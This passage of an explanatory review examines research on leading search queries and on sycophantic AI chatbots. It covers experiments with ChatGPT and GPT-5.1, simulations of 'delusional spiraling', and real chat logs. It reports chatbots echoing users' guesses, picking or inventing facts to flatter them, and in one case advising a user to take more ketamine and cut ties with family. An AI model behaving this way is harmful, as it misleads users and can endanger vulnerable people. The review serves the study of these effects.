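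A leading question doesn't always reflect a belief. Someone who asks whether a drug will work may simply have a prescription for it. Paruchuri and colleagues did not know what the users believed, so their count shows how common leading wording is but can't explain why people use it.

### What one-sided results do to beliefs

Leung and Urminsky tested whether the wording of a search affects people's beliefs. In six studies with 1,658 participants, they randomly assigned each person one of two opposite search terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Participants searched for the term on Google, uploaded a screenshot and rated their beliefs. Because the assignment was random, any difference in beliefs between the two groups must come from the terms.

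A further check ruled out an effect of the search wording alone. The researchers told 251 people that they were seeing results for caffeine's benefits, its risks, or both, but showed all of them the same page. Beliefs did not differ between the groups.

The next study used ChatGPT instead of Google. ChatGPT was then running GPT-3.5, a model several generations old by December 2026. Each of the 774 participants read one of eight answers, two for each of four topics. The table gives the gaps between groups as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). With a d of 0.5, the average person in the higher-scoring group scored above about 69% of the other group.

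| Topic | Terms that leaned | Correlation with belief | Gap after Google (d) | Gap after ChatGPT (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | 0.1 (as printed) |
| Gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Coronavirus | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | not tested |
| Bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | not tested |

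The 0.1 gap for caffeine must be a misprint. Leung and Urminsky give a p-value below 0.001 for every topic in the ChatGPT study, and with about 190 people per topic, a gap would have to be nearly 0.5 to produce a p-value that low.

ChatGPT's answers mentioned the other side. The one on caffeine's benefits, for example, warned that too much can cause insomnia, an upset stomach and muscle tremors. In an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Urminsky says the answers usually give a few detailed paragraphs on what the user asked about, followed by a caveat, and concludes that the caveat is not enough. The experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion. People's beliefs still diverged after they read answers with caveats, but nobody read the same answers without them, so the caveats may have reduced the gap. On nuclear energy, the gap was much smaller after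 ChatGPT than after Google, but the two studies used different people, and on crime rates the gap was larger after ChatGPT.

The participants in this study also did not converse with ChatGPT. They read a fixed reply to a question they had not asked, and could not ask follow-up questions. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), an experiment with mock results pages, has the same limitation. The paper notes that real results depend on people's queries, which their existing attitudes often shape. Fixed texts are good for isolating an answer's effect on a reader, but they can't show what happens when people react to an answer by asking something else.

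*AI-Supported Information Seeking* reports another experiment, which tested the content of AI answers separately from their tone. The topic was ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates, and many participants knew little about it. The answers were either for or against it, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. The slant of the information strongly affected attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller, separate effect. Prior familiarity with ranked-choice voting gave people some protection. This fits Leung and Urminsky's account, in which one-sided content is the main influence even if the tool never flatters anyone.

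The effect also influenced people's choices. Leung and Urminsky assigned 346 students in the Netherlands to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then offered each of them a caffeinated or decaffeinated energy drink to take home. Among those who searched for benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks. The students chose minutes after reading about caffeine, so the study can't show how long the effect lasts.

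### How much of a belief survives because of the search

Random assignment gives good evidence that one-sided results change beliefs, but it overstates the everyday effect, because most people type something neutral. The caffeine figures allow a rough estimate of that effect. On a seven-point scale, people told to search for benefits ended up at 5.06 on average and people told to search for risks at 3.51, a gap of 1.55 points. In the model above, about 16% of believers search for benefits and 9% for risks, and doubters do the reverse. One search would then move the two groups apart by an average of about (0.16 − 0.09) × 1.55, or a tenth of a point. Almost all of that would come from the minority who typed a leaning term, and for them the effect could be large.

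Leung and Urminsky directly measured how initial beliefs affect search terms and later beliefs in a study of 751 people. Everyone rated their beliefs about caffeine and wrote a search term. Half then searched with their own term, while the others had to use "caffeine health benefits and risks", and everyone rated their beliefs again. Among people who used their own terms, each extra point of initial belief was associated with an extra 0.64 of a point of final belief. Only 0.045 of that, about 7%, came through the direction of the search term. The rest persisted for other reasons, some of them sensible, since a person who already knows something about caffeine shouldn't forget it after reading one page of results.

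With the broad term, the link between initial and final belief was weaker, with a slope of 0.55. Leung and Urminsky report that the difference between the groups was statistically significant, but their numbers are hard to reconcile. The two slopes differ by 0.09, but the reported test gives a difference of 0.14, and a difference of 0.09 would not be significant given the slopes' margins of error. The evidence that broader results reduce the influence of existing beliefs is therefore weaker than the evidence that one-sided results change people's beliefs.

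In another study, 674 people named a food or drink they were unsure about and typed their own query about it into what they thought was a new search engine. The engine ignored the query and returned Google's results for either the benefits or the risks of that item. Beliefs averaged 4.30 among people shown the benefits and 3.62 among people shown the risks. The paper reports an effect size (d) of 1.97 for this gap, but its other statistics imply about 0.35. People found both sets of results equally useful and relevant, so they had little reason to suspect that the results were one-sided.

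### Remedies for one-sided searching

A small study of the simplest remedy, searching again, gave no sign that people notice the bias in their first search and correct it in the second. Leung and Urminsky had 130 people look up caffeine in their own words and asked half of them to run a second search. Final beliefs correlated with initial beliefs at least as strongly after two searches (r = 0.73) as after one (r = 0.58).

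Asking people to think about the opposite search helped more. The researchers assigned 431 people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, and asked them how their beliefs might have differed had they used the other term. The gap between the two groups' beliefs was 1.67 points when the question came after people had rated their beliefs, but 0.87 when it came before the search. Some of that reduction may have come from people giving more cautious ratings after thinking about the other side, without having learned anything new.

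Neither study required people to run the opposite search, which the psychologist Tom Stafford recommends. In *Confirmation bias in search*, Stafford describes asking Google whether Sheffield was an unsafe city. The answer was that it was the most dangerous major city in South Yorkshire, which has no other major city. When he asked whether it was a safe city, the answer was that it was among the safest major cities in the UK. Anyone who saw both answers would trust each less. But other people who tried opposite questions got consistent answers, and Stafford wonders whether he showed confirmation bias himself by stopping at the first example that fitted.

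*MetaCues* (2026) tested a tool that prompts people to reflect while they search with generative AI. Their queries became somewhat more varied on one of two topics, but the tool had no significant effect on how long they searched, how much they typed or how many sources they opened.

Changing the search tool worked more reliably than asking users to change their behaviour. Leung and Urminsky built a search engine that secretly replaced or supplemented people's own results. When 193 people looked up caffeine, half saw the top results for their own search term, and half saw those results alternating with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". The people who saw the mixed list had more favourable beliefs about caffeine (4.72 against 4.22). In a study of 770 people on how thinking abilities change with age, a balanced set of results made views of ageing more positive, raising the average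 score from 3.28 to 3.88.

The chatbot version of this experiment had 793 participants. Each wrote a question about age and mental ability, which the researchers passed to ChatGPT with instructions the participant could not see. They told ChatGPT to give one group the most relevant and accurate answer (narrow) and the other a balanced answer with pros and cons and several perspectives (broad). Both kinds of answer were about 250 words long. The average belief was 3.40 after the narrow answers and 3.98 after the broad ones, an effect size (d) of about 0.39. People rated the two kinds about equally useful and relevant, which matters to developers who might otherwise expect broad answers to annoy their customers.

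Another 101 people answered questions about a hypothetical "Search Broadly" button, and 84% said they would be interested in using one. Saying so takes little effort, and Urminsky concedes in the interview that people might not press the button often. He still favours it, partly because seeing it would remind users that no single set of results is the correct one.

Leung and Urminsky describe all this as promoting belief updating, but the remedy studies only compared the average beliefs of groups that had seen different results. An average can rise without people who disagree moving closer together. In another study, people who saw results for their own caffeine searches ended up about as negative about caffeine as people who saw only results about its risks, which suggests that the typical search already leaned toward risks. Broadening such searches would shift most people's beliefs in one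 direction.

No one checked whether the new beliefs were more accurate. If an answer about ageing dwells on decline, instructing the AI to give pros and cons will tend to add good news, and readers will become more optimistic whether or not the evidence justifies it.

### When broader answers mislead

Leung and Urminsky chose caffeine for most of their studies partly because the evidence supports both benefits and risks, so a reader who sees both is better informed. But showing a range of views would do harm on a question with one right answer. They give the example of Barack Obama's birthplace, where a search tool that did this would have to include the conspiracy theory that he was born outside the United States. Urminsky says in the interview that a broader range of results helps only if the added material is as good as what was there before.

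An illustration with invented numbers shows how breadth can help some users and harm others. Suppose that a conspiracy-minded query brings up ten results, eight of them false, that an ordinary query brings up ten accurate ones, and that a "both sides" query brings up ten of which two are false. A tool that fills half of every page from the "both sides" list will show the conspiracy-minded user five false results instead of eight. It will show the ordinary user one instead of none. If a share f of users start with the conspiracy-minded query, the average number of false results falls only if

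3f > 1 × (1 − f),

which means that f must exceed a quarter. On most settled questions, far fewer people than that hold the false view, and breadth would spread it more than dilute it. The sum treats every false result as equally harmful, though. Three fewer false pages may do more good for a person deep in a conspiracy theory than one extra does harm to somebody who will laugh at it.

Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with correcting presuppositions, where a check that helps the few users who need it can make answers worse for everyone else. Here, too, the tool would have to identify which questions are open before deciding how to answer, and a model that could do that reliably would have less need for a rule about balance.

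A search tool can make a leading question neutral without requiring an answer that gives both sides. When Microsoft first added GPT-4 to its search engine Bing, it sometimes rewrote what people typed. It turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", and "gas prices will go up" into "gas prices prediction". The first rewrite calls for both sides, while the second leaves room for a one-sided answer if the evidence supports one. Urminsky reports that the narrow search effect disappeared on topics where Bing rewrote the query into a balanced one. However, Bing did this inconsistently, and Leung and Urminsky still found the effect when they tested Bing on the topic of caffeine with 296 people. An open question such as "where was Obama born?" would remove the user's slant and still allow a one-sided answer, which in this case is the correct one.

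Leung and Urminsky expect their findings to apply to beliefs that people hold loosely enough to change. They mostly avoided hot-button political topics, and in the study on ageing they did not mention President Biden, whose age had prompted the debate, so that party loyalty would not interfere.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

In an earlier pair of experiments on political topics, *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked whether people put more one-sided questions to a chatbot than to a search engine. They gave 115 Americans a disputed policy to research, such as universal health care or canceling student debt, and asked them to make at least three queries and write a short essay. One group used a conventional search engine. The other two used a chatbot built on a 2023 version of GPT-4, one with links to its sources and one without. All three systems drew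 on the same balanced collection of articles.

Each person's score was the share of their queries that favoured their existing view minus the share that opposed it. The average score was 1.5% with the search engine, 15.0% with the plain chatbot and 16.2% with the chatbot that gave links. Since people wrote three or four queries each, a score of 15% means about one extra supportive query for every two people. Most queries were neutral, and the paper's figures imply that this was true of about three-quarters even among users of the plain chatbot.

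Sharma and colleagues suggest that people write to a chatbot more like they talk to a person, in full sentences that leave room for opinions. One participant called American colleges overpriced and greedy, then asked whether that was the real issue. Someone typing keywords into a search box would probably have left out the opinion.

The extra one-sidedness had mixed effects. People's attitudes hardly changed in any group, and about 35% more of the sentences in their essays supported their original view than opposed it, whichever system they had used. But when everyone then read two new articles, one on each side, chatbot users favoured the article they agreed with by 1.8 or 1.9 points on a five-point agreement scale, compared with 0.8 for search engine users. Sharma and colleagues count this as polarisation, though oddly it appeared in judgements of unfamiliar articles but not in people's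 stated opinions or their own writing. A larger experiment would have to confirm it.

Counting queries also misses the choices search engine users make when they click on results. On average, they opened 4.5 articles on their own side and 3.3 on the other. They may have been almost as selective as the chatbot users, but at a later step, when choosing what to read. Chatbot users had no list to choose from, but they spent longer on answers that agreed with them (117 seconds) than on those that didn't (79 seconds).

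In the second experiment, the researchers gave 148 new participants a chatbot that either reinforced or challenged their existing view, and compared them with the 75 people who had used a neutral chatbot in the first experiment. The score for one-sided querying was 42.9% with the reinforcing chatbot, 15.6% with the neutral one and 12.3% with the challenging one.

Some of that jump could be mechanical, because a chatbot that talks mainly about the benefits of universal health care naturally prompts questions about benefits, whatever the user prefers. But if that were the whole explanation, the challenging chatbot should have pulled people's questions towards the other side just as strongly, and it had almost no effect on them. People seem to have followed the chatbot's lead mainly when it agreed with them. Users of the reinforcing chatbot also did not rate it as significantly more biased towards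 their view than users of the neutral chatbot rated theirs. The challenging chatbot did affect people's essays, which still leaned towards their original view, but by 16%, compared with 35% for the neutral chatbot and 52% for the reinforcing one. Each session had three or four queries, and longer exchanges with agreeable chatbots could have different effects.

*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) is the closest comparison using newer models. In the study, 362 people from New York and New Jersey looked through several thousand real events for one they would like to attend, with a chance of winning the ticket. Some used menus and a search box, some used a chatbot, and some had both. The event categories were music, sports, and arts and theatre. Chatbot users searched an average of 1.10 categories, menu users 1.87, and people with both tools 1.62. Chatbot users also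 looked more often for things the catalogue did not contain, such as food events.

The narrower search led to worse choices, at least for people who arrived with no particular event in mind. They valued the event they chose at about $16 less if they had used the chatbot instead of the menus. People who already knew what they wanted did equally well with either.

Allu and Kagan found no significant difference between GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but the comparison was limited because all three received the same list of events from the same search software and differed only in the text they wrote around it. Participants also had no belief to defend. The experiment does show that a blank chat box can narrow a search even without flattery or political loyalty. A menu shows people options they have not thought of and lets them try one with a click, whereas chatbot users have to think of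 an option before they can ask for it.

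## Can an agreeable AI mislead someone who reasons well?

In many of the experiments so far, people helped to mislead themselves by wording a question to suit a belief or favouring an article they agreed with. Two papers from February 2026 consider a user who does neither and weighs all the evidence correctly. Both find that an agreeable AI can still make her confident of something false, mainly because she misunderstands how the AI chooses what to tell her.

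Weighing evidence correctly here means following Bayes' rule. A person multiplies the odds she gave a hypothesis before seeing the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Someone who does this can still be misled if she is mistaken about where the evidence came from, because her likelihood ratios will then be wrong.

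### An AI that echoes the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths start with a user who has some evidence, d₀, and a degree of belief in each of several hypotheses, written p(h | d₀). She tells the AI one hypothesis, h*, and it replies with an example, d₁. Each example adds log p(d | h) to the score of hypothesis h. If the AI ignores h* and draws its examples from the real process, then over many examples the hypothesis that best predicts the real data gets the highest score, and if the truth is among the hypotheses she is considering, her belief in it approaches 1.

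An agreeable AI draws the example from h* instead. The user doesn't know this, so she updates as usual:

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) ÷ Σ p(d₁ | h′) × p(h′ | d₀),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′. To get the average belief across many such users, one weights each result by how often it comes up. Batista and Griffiths assume that users name each hypothesis as often as they believe it, so the example d₁ comes up with frequency

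Σ p(d₁ | h*) × p(h* | d₀).

This is the same sum as the denominator, so the two cancel, leaving p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀). Adding this up over every possible example d₁ gives p(h | d₀), because the probabilities p(d₁ | h) sum to 1. So on average, users believe h exactly as strongly as they did before they asked.

Individual users do change their minds, as an example using the numbers from 2 to 20 shows. Suppose the real rule is "any three even numbers", which allows 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ordered triples, and the only rival is "even numbers rising by 2", which allows eight. A user who favours the narrow rule tells the AI so, and it gives her 8-10-12. If she takes this as a random draw from the triples the real rule allows, it had a 1 in 8 chance of coming up under the narrow rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the broad one, so she multiplies her odds for the narrow rule by 125. If she knows that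 the AI is echoing her, she expects a triple that rises by 2 whichever rule is true, so her odds should stay the same.

Suppose 100 users are each 80% sure of the narrow rule. Eighty of them name it and see a triple that rises by 2, which raises their confidence from 80% (odds of 4 to 1) to 99.8% (500 to 1). The other 20 name the broad rule and see a triple drawn from it, such as 14-4-10, which nearly always rules out the narrow one. The average belief in the narrow rule is still 80%, but almost everyone is now certain, and 80 people are certain of the wrong rule. The 20 who are right were lucky, because the AI would have agreed with whichever rule they named.

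Wason's students were safer than AI users in one respect. If a careful student proposed 8-10-12 and Wason said it fitted, the student would have gained no confidence from the answer, because the numbers fitted both the student's guess and the actual rule. When an AI supplies the same numbers, they look like independent evidence.

Batista and Griffiths describe two versions of the later rounds. In the first, the user names a hypothesis again each round. In the second, the AI keeps drawing examples from the hypothesis she named at the start. Both versions produce the same spread of final beliefs across users, but only the second guarantees that each user grows surer of her starting hypothesis. In the first, she is still more likely to end up with that hypothesis than with any other she might have reached by chance.

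The averaging result depends on users naming hypotheses in proportion to their belief. If all 100 users had named the hypothesis they believed most, they would all have seen triples that rise by 2, and the average belief in the wrong rule would have risen from 80% to 99.8%. Real users may well behave more like this, which would make the problem worse than it is in the theorem.

The ideal user is misled by treating the AI's examples as random draws from the truth. An older experiment suggests that people only partly reason this way. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) tested whether people favour the narrowest hypothesis that fits the examples, as the factor of 125 implies they should. They did so more often when he told them that the examples were random draws than when he didn't, but not consistently. Real users therefore probably gain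 less confidence from an echo than the ideal user does.

### Wason's task with an AI supplying the numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested the theory on 557 people recruited online. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ran the game, and the hidden rule was that all three numbers in a sequence must be even. Each participant saw three sequences, starting with 2-4-6. After each one, they guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. The AI chose the second and third sequences, which gave it only two chances to help or mislead. The researchers split participants into five groups and gave the AI different instructions for each.

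| Group | What the AI did | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Showed sequences from a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | Chose even numbers that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | Praised the participant's thinking, with no instruction about sequences | 11.8% | charted only |
| Confirming | Chose even numbers that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
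| Default | Ran the game with no instruction about how to choose sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who played with the default AI. The gap was 23.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. In the confirming group, all the sequences the AI was told to choose fitted the real rule, so the AI could mislead people without showing them anything false.

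However, the gap between the random and default groups was an exploratory finding, and the comparisons of discovery rates that Batista and Griffiths had planned gave weaker results. The 5.7-point difference between the disconfirming and confirming groups was not statistically significant, and the 8.2-point difference between the disconfirming and default groups was significant only on a one-sided test. The planned comparisons of confidence gave much clearer results. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points in the confirming group and fell by 15.8 points in the disconfirming group.

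Oddly, random sequences helped more than sequences chosen to prove people wrong. One possible reason is that a disconfirming sequence can rule out too little. If someone guesses "rising by 2", the AI might reply with 2-8-14, which refutes that guess but still fits "rising even numbers". Of the 1,000 triples of even numbers from 2 to 20, only 120 are in rising order, so a random one has an 88% chance of refuting both guesses.

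In the random group, 16.1% of people left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, perhaps because being wrong repeatedly is discouraging. This difference in dropout can't account for the main result. Even if nobody who left the random group would have found the rule, its discovery rate would have been roughly 25%. Even if all of them had gained the maximum 100 points of confidence, the group's average would have fallen by more than 30 points.

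Batista and Griffiths also report that the default AI was statistically equivalent to the confirming one, but their test was lenient. It counted two groups as equivalent if their discovery rates differed by less than 11.9 points, so the default group could have passed with a rate of zero or with twice the confirming group's rate. The limit for changes in confidence was similarly wide, at 11.3 points. The default AI did raise confidence by itself, but the experiment doesn't show whether it raised it as much as the confirming AI did.

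The results also don't prove that GPT-5.1 chose its sequences to please anyone. A language model asked for three even numbers might write something tidy like 8-10-12 whatever the user has guessed. A version of the default group in which the AI never received the guesses would have separated the two explanations. Praise seems to matter less than the choice of examples, since people in the agreeable group found the rule at least as often as people in the default group.

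The task was abstract and the stakes were low. Participants earned $1.10, took a median of 5.4 minutes, and had no prior opinion about the rule. Batista and Griffiths say the effect might be weaker for political or social beliefs, because those are harder to shift, or stronger, because developers train models to avoid giving offence on those subjects. GPT-5.1 was also no longer a current model by December 2026.

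### Simulated spirals

The other February paper deals with longer conversations. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) set out to explain why some people became dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after talking to a chatbot at length. One was Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 such cases.

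The model reduces the user's belief to a single yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps. The user first states an opinion, choosing a side with probability equal to her current belief in it. The bot then privately looks up two relevant facts and chooses one claim to report. Finally, the user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The important step is the third, where an impartial bot picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic bot reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, true or not. Suppose the user says she has doubts about the flu shot, and the day's two headlines are that a study found no link between vaccines and autism and that a child had a severe allergic reaction. The impartial bot is equally likely to mention either. The sycophantic bot mentions the allergic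 reaction or invents a study that did find a link. If she had said vaccines were safe, it would have supported that instead, because it isn't set up to convince her that they are dangerous.

Chandra and colleagues gave each fact a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and started every simulated user at 50% confidence in the truth. They varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user at any point became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

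With these settings, each reported fact multiplies the odds of the side it supports by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. An undecided user reaches 99% confidence once she has heard 12 more facts on one side than on the other, since 1.5¹² is about 130. With an impartial bot, the chance that she reaches 99% confidence in the false side is at most (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8%.

When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became convinced of the false belief and the other half became equally sure of the true one. The bot's replies contained no information about the world, so the outcome depended on which way each user leaned early on. That lean could change, since a user who is 60% confident in one side after one round has a 40% chance of arguing the other side in the next. The settings imply that about 74% of users finish on the side they named first, so Chandra and colleagues overstate the link when they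 say that the outcome follows the opinion a user first expresses.

The spiral rate was already significantly above the impartial baseline when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. To separate the effect of flattery from that of falsehood, the researchers also simulated a bot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled users too, but less often than the sycophantic bot at every level. The settings imply that about 23% of users would pass the threshold if this bot invented every reply, compared with 50% for the sycophantic bot. The difference comes from feedback, because a random falsehood is as likely to counteract the previous one as to reinforce it.

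This bot always picks the most flattering claim. The one in Batista and Griffiths' theorem is less extreme because it samples examples from the user's hypothesis, so it sometimes picks one that fits a rival hypothesis better. A user who is 60% sure of something will be 61.5% sure, on average, after the next round with this bot, but would still average 60% with the theorem's bot.

The feedback also depends on the user stating an opinion in every round. Dubois and colleagues found that chatbots were far less sycophantic when people asked questions instead, and a user who asked only neutral questions would give this bot nothing to agree with. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes a later extension of the model by Gallacher, in which the chatbot's sycophancy grows with the user's satisfaction, and this speeds up the spiral.

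### True facts and forewarned users

Stopping the bot from making things up helped only partly in simulations by Chandra and colleagues. Their "factual" sycophant had to report one of the two true facts but could choose which. Spirals became less common, but their frequency still rose with sycophancy.

A sycophantic bot can mislead a user with true statements by choosing which facts to report. Both of the facts available to it point towards the truth 36% of the time and away from it 16% of the time. In the remaining 48%, one fact points each way, so the bot can choose. If the user states the false opinion, an always-sycophantic bot can find a fact to support it 64% of the time (16 + 48), compared with 40% for an impartial bot. If she states the true opinion, the sycophantic bot can support it 84% of the time. An undecided user voices each side equally often, so she hears as much in favour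 of the truth as she would from an impartial bot. But if a run of bad luck takes her belief in the truth below about 29%, most of the facts she hears will support the error, and her belief will tend to fall further. At most about 15% of users would spiral in this way, compared with half when the bot can invent facts.

The user wrongly assumes that the bot picks its facts at random, so a second remedy is to warn her that it may not. Chandra and colleagues simulated an informed user who knows exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its claims but not how often the bot is sycophantic. She starts by treating every level of sycophancy as equally likely, and in each round she updates her beliefs about both the question and the bot.

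Warned users spiralled much less often. On average they worked out roughly how sycophantic their bot was, and if it was very sycophantic they ignored it and stayed near 50%. But their spiral rate was still significantly above the baseline when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. At 60% and above the rate fell again, because a bot that agrees nearly every time is easy to detect. A half-sycophantic bot is harder to detect, and users keep listening to it because some of what it reports is informative.

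Combining the remedies did not end the problem either. With a factual bot and a warned user, spirals became more common as sycophancy increased, and were significantly above the baseline from 20% sycophancy upwards. For warned users, the factual bot was more dangerous than the one that invented claims. Chandra and colleagues suggest that its sycophancy is harder to detect, which makes sense, since a bot that can state only facts sometimes has to disagree.

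They compare this with a result from economics called Bayesian persuasion, in which a prosecutor can sway a judge who knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and that the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Without further evidence, the judge convicts nobody. The prosecutor then commissions a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. The judge knows this, correctly concludes that a flagged defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and convicts all 60.

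Like the judge in this example, the warned user is never wrong about the odds, which limits how badly she can do. If someone starts undecided and has a correct model of her source, Bayes' rule guarantees that she will wrongly reach 99% confidence in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. The warned user's model is correct by construction, so her average spiral rate can't be much above 1%. The large effects in the paper, up to 50%, occur among users who reason perfectly but falsely assume that the bot is impartial.

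An extra fraction of a percent could still matter. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. But the simulated rates don't show how many real users are at risk. The paper cites an estimate that current models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time. At 60%, the simulation's settings imply that more than a third of unwarned users would become almost certain of a falsehood. That doesn't happen to a third of the people who use chatbots. Most people don't spend 100 rounds on one question, and they can check what a chatbot tells them against their friends, newspapers and memories. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* likewise notes that the model is highly simplified and leaves open how often spirals really occur.

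### Spirals in real chat logs

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the same feedback in real conversations. Nineteen people who had experienced delusional episodes while using chatbots donated logs containing 390,447 messages. At least ten of the 19 had mostly used GPT-4o. An AI system labelled 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

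The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes further ones more likely, an effect that fades over time. A version in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs far better than one in which the chatbots only echoed their users. Users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots, whose effect on users was weaker but lasted longer.

The largest influence overall was the effect of a chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which the simulations leave out. On average, the chatbots' past endorsements multiplied the odds of another by about 3, while the users' past endorsements multiplied them by about 1.3. Chandra and colleagues' bot has no memory of what it said before. If a user changes her mind, it therefore agrees with her new opinion in the next round, whereas a real chatbot may go on defending the old one.

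The participants were an extreme group, since they had severe episodes and chose to give their logs to a study of chatbot harms. Human raters judged that about a third of the user messages the AI system marked as delusional were not. The method shows that one thing tended to follow another, not that one caused the other. Mehta and colleagues point out that the decisive experiment, trying to induce delusions in people, would be unethical.

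### Users who allow for flattery

An experiment on ordinary decisions is more reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to divide savings, or how much tax somebody owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made about a third of the decisions without talking to an AI. For the rest, they first talked to GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o for up to four minutes, and in half of those conversations the researchers had told the AI to help the participant feel confident in their leaning.

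Even without that instruction, the AI was sycophantic, and about 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without a chat. Their choices started about one standard deviation apart, so the AI closed roughly a fifth of the gap. On tasks with a right answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% had expected the AI to move people further apart.

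Extra sycophancy removed most of the benefit. When the AI was told to build up people's confidence, the gap was about as wide as with no chat.

Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model in which the AI's advice contains real information plus a slant. Two users have different estimates of some quantity, and Δμ is the gap between them. The AI has its own noisy estimate, and it shifts what it tells each user by an amount β in the direction she leans. The users expect a slant of β̄ and subtract it before taking the advice into account with weight w. The gap then changes by

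w × [2(β − β̄) − Δμ].

If users expect the right amount of slant, β − β̄ is zero and the gap always shrinks, however sycophantic the AI is.

As an invented example, suppose one user's estimate is 10, the other's is −10, and the AI's is 2, but the AI slants its answer by 3 toward each user's view. It tells the first user 5 and the second −1. If both know about the slant, they correct for it and recover the AI's estimate of 2. Each then averages that with their own estimate, so they end up at 6 and −4, and the gap between them falls from 20 to 10. If neither suspects a slant, they average in the answers they were given and end up at 7.5 and −5.5, so the gap falls only to 13. An unsuspected slant would drive them further apart only if it were more than 10, half of the original gap.

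In this model, even naive users usually converge, whereas the naive users in the February papers become more extreme. The models differ in how much truth an agreeable reply contains. Batista and Griffiths' AI conveys only the user's own guess, so someone who believes the rule is "rising by 2" has no reason to doubt it after seeing a triple such as 8-10-12. In Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations, 38% of the considerations went against the user's leaning. Their data fit this explanation, since choices converged more when the AI raised a larger share of opposing considerations or stated more facts.

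Some evidence also suggests that people learn to discount flattery. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less. The model predicts this if experience teaches people what slant to expect, but the two groups may also differ in other ways. However, the decisions were mostly unfamiliar, and the conversations lasted about three minutes. Someone who has spent weeks developing a theory with a chatbot has a firmer opinion than these participants did and has heard far more agreement.

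Wary users can also change companies' incentives. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its AI to look as reliable as it advertises, to users who don't know how reliable it is on their subject. The company gains nothing from agreement itself. But if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, its best policy is to slant some answers towards what users already believe, presumably because users are less likely to catch those errors. If users check every answer at the same rate, the company instead has an incentive to exaggerate how far its answers differ from what users believe. In their model, no pattern of checking makes truthful reporting the company's best policy.

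## What do agreeing and disagreeing chatbots do to people's views?

Most of the decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were unfamiliar, so the participants had few existing views to defend. Researchers have also tested chatbots on subjects where people have firmer views, such as gun control, who was to blame for a quarrel, and whether the government is hiding something. People became surer of their views after talking to chatbots told to agree with them. Believers in conspiracy theories became less sure of theirs when a chatbot was told to use evidence to argue against them.

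### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants rated their position on a political issue and their certainty about it before and after a short conversation with a chatbot. Hedrih (2026) describes the groups in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm one group's views on gun control and to question another's. A third group discussed gun control with GPT-4o without any such instruction, and a control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment had 1,019 participants and used GPT-5, with abortion, immigration or universal healthcare as the political issue.

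The agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones made them less so. The agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

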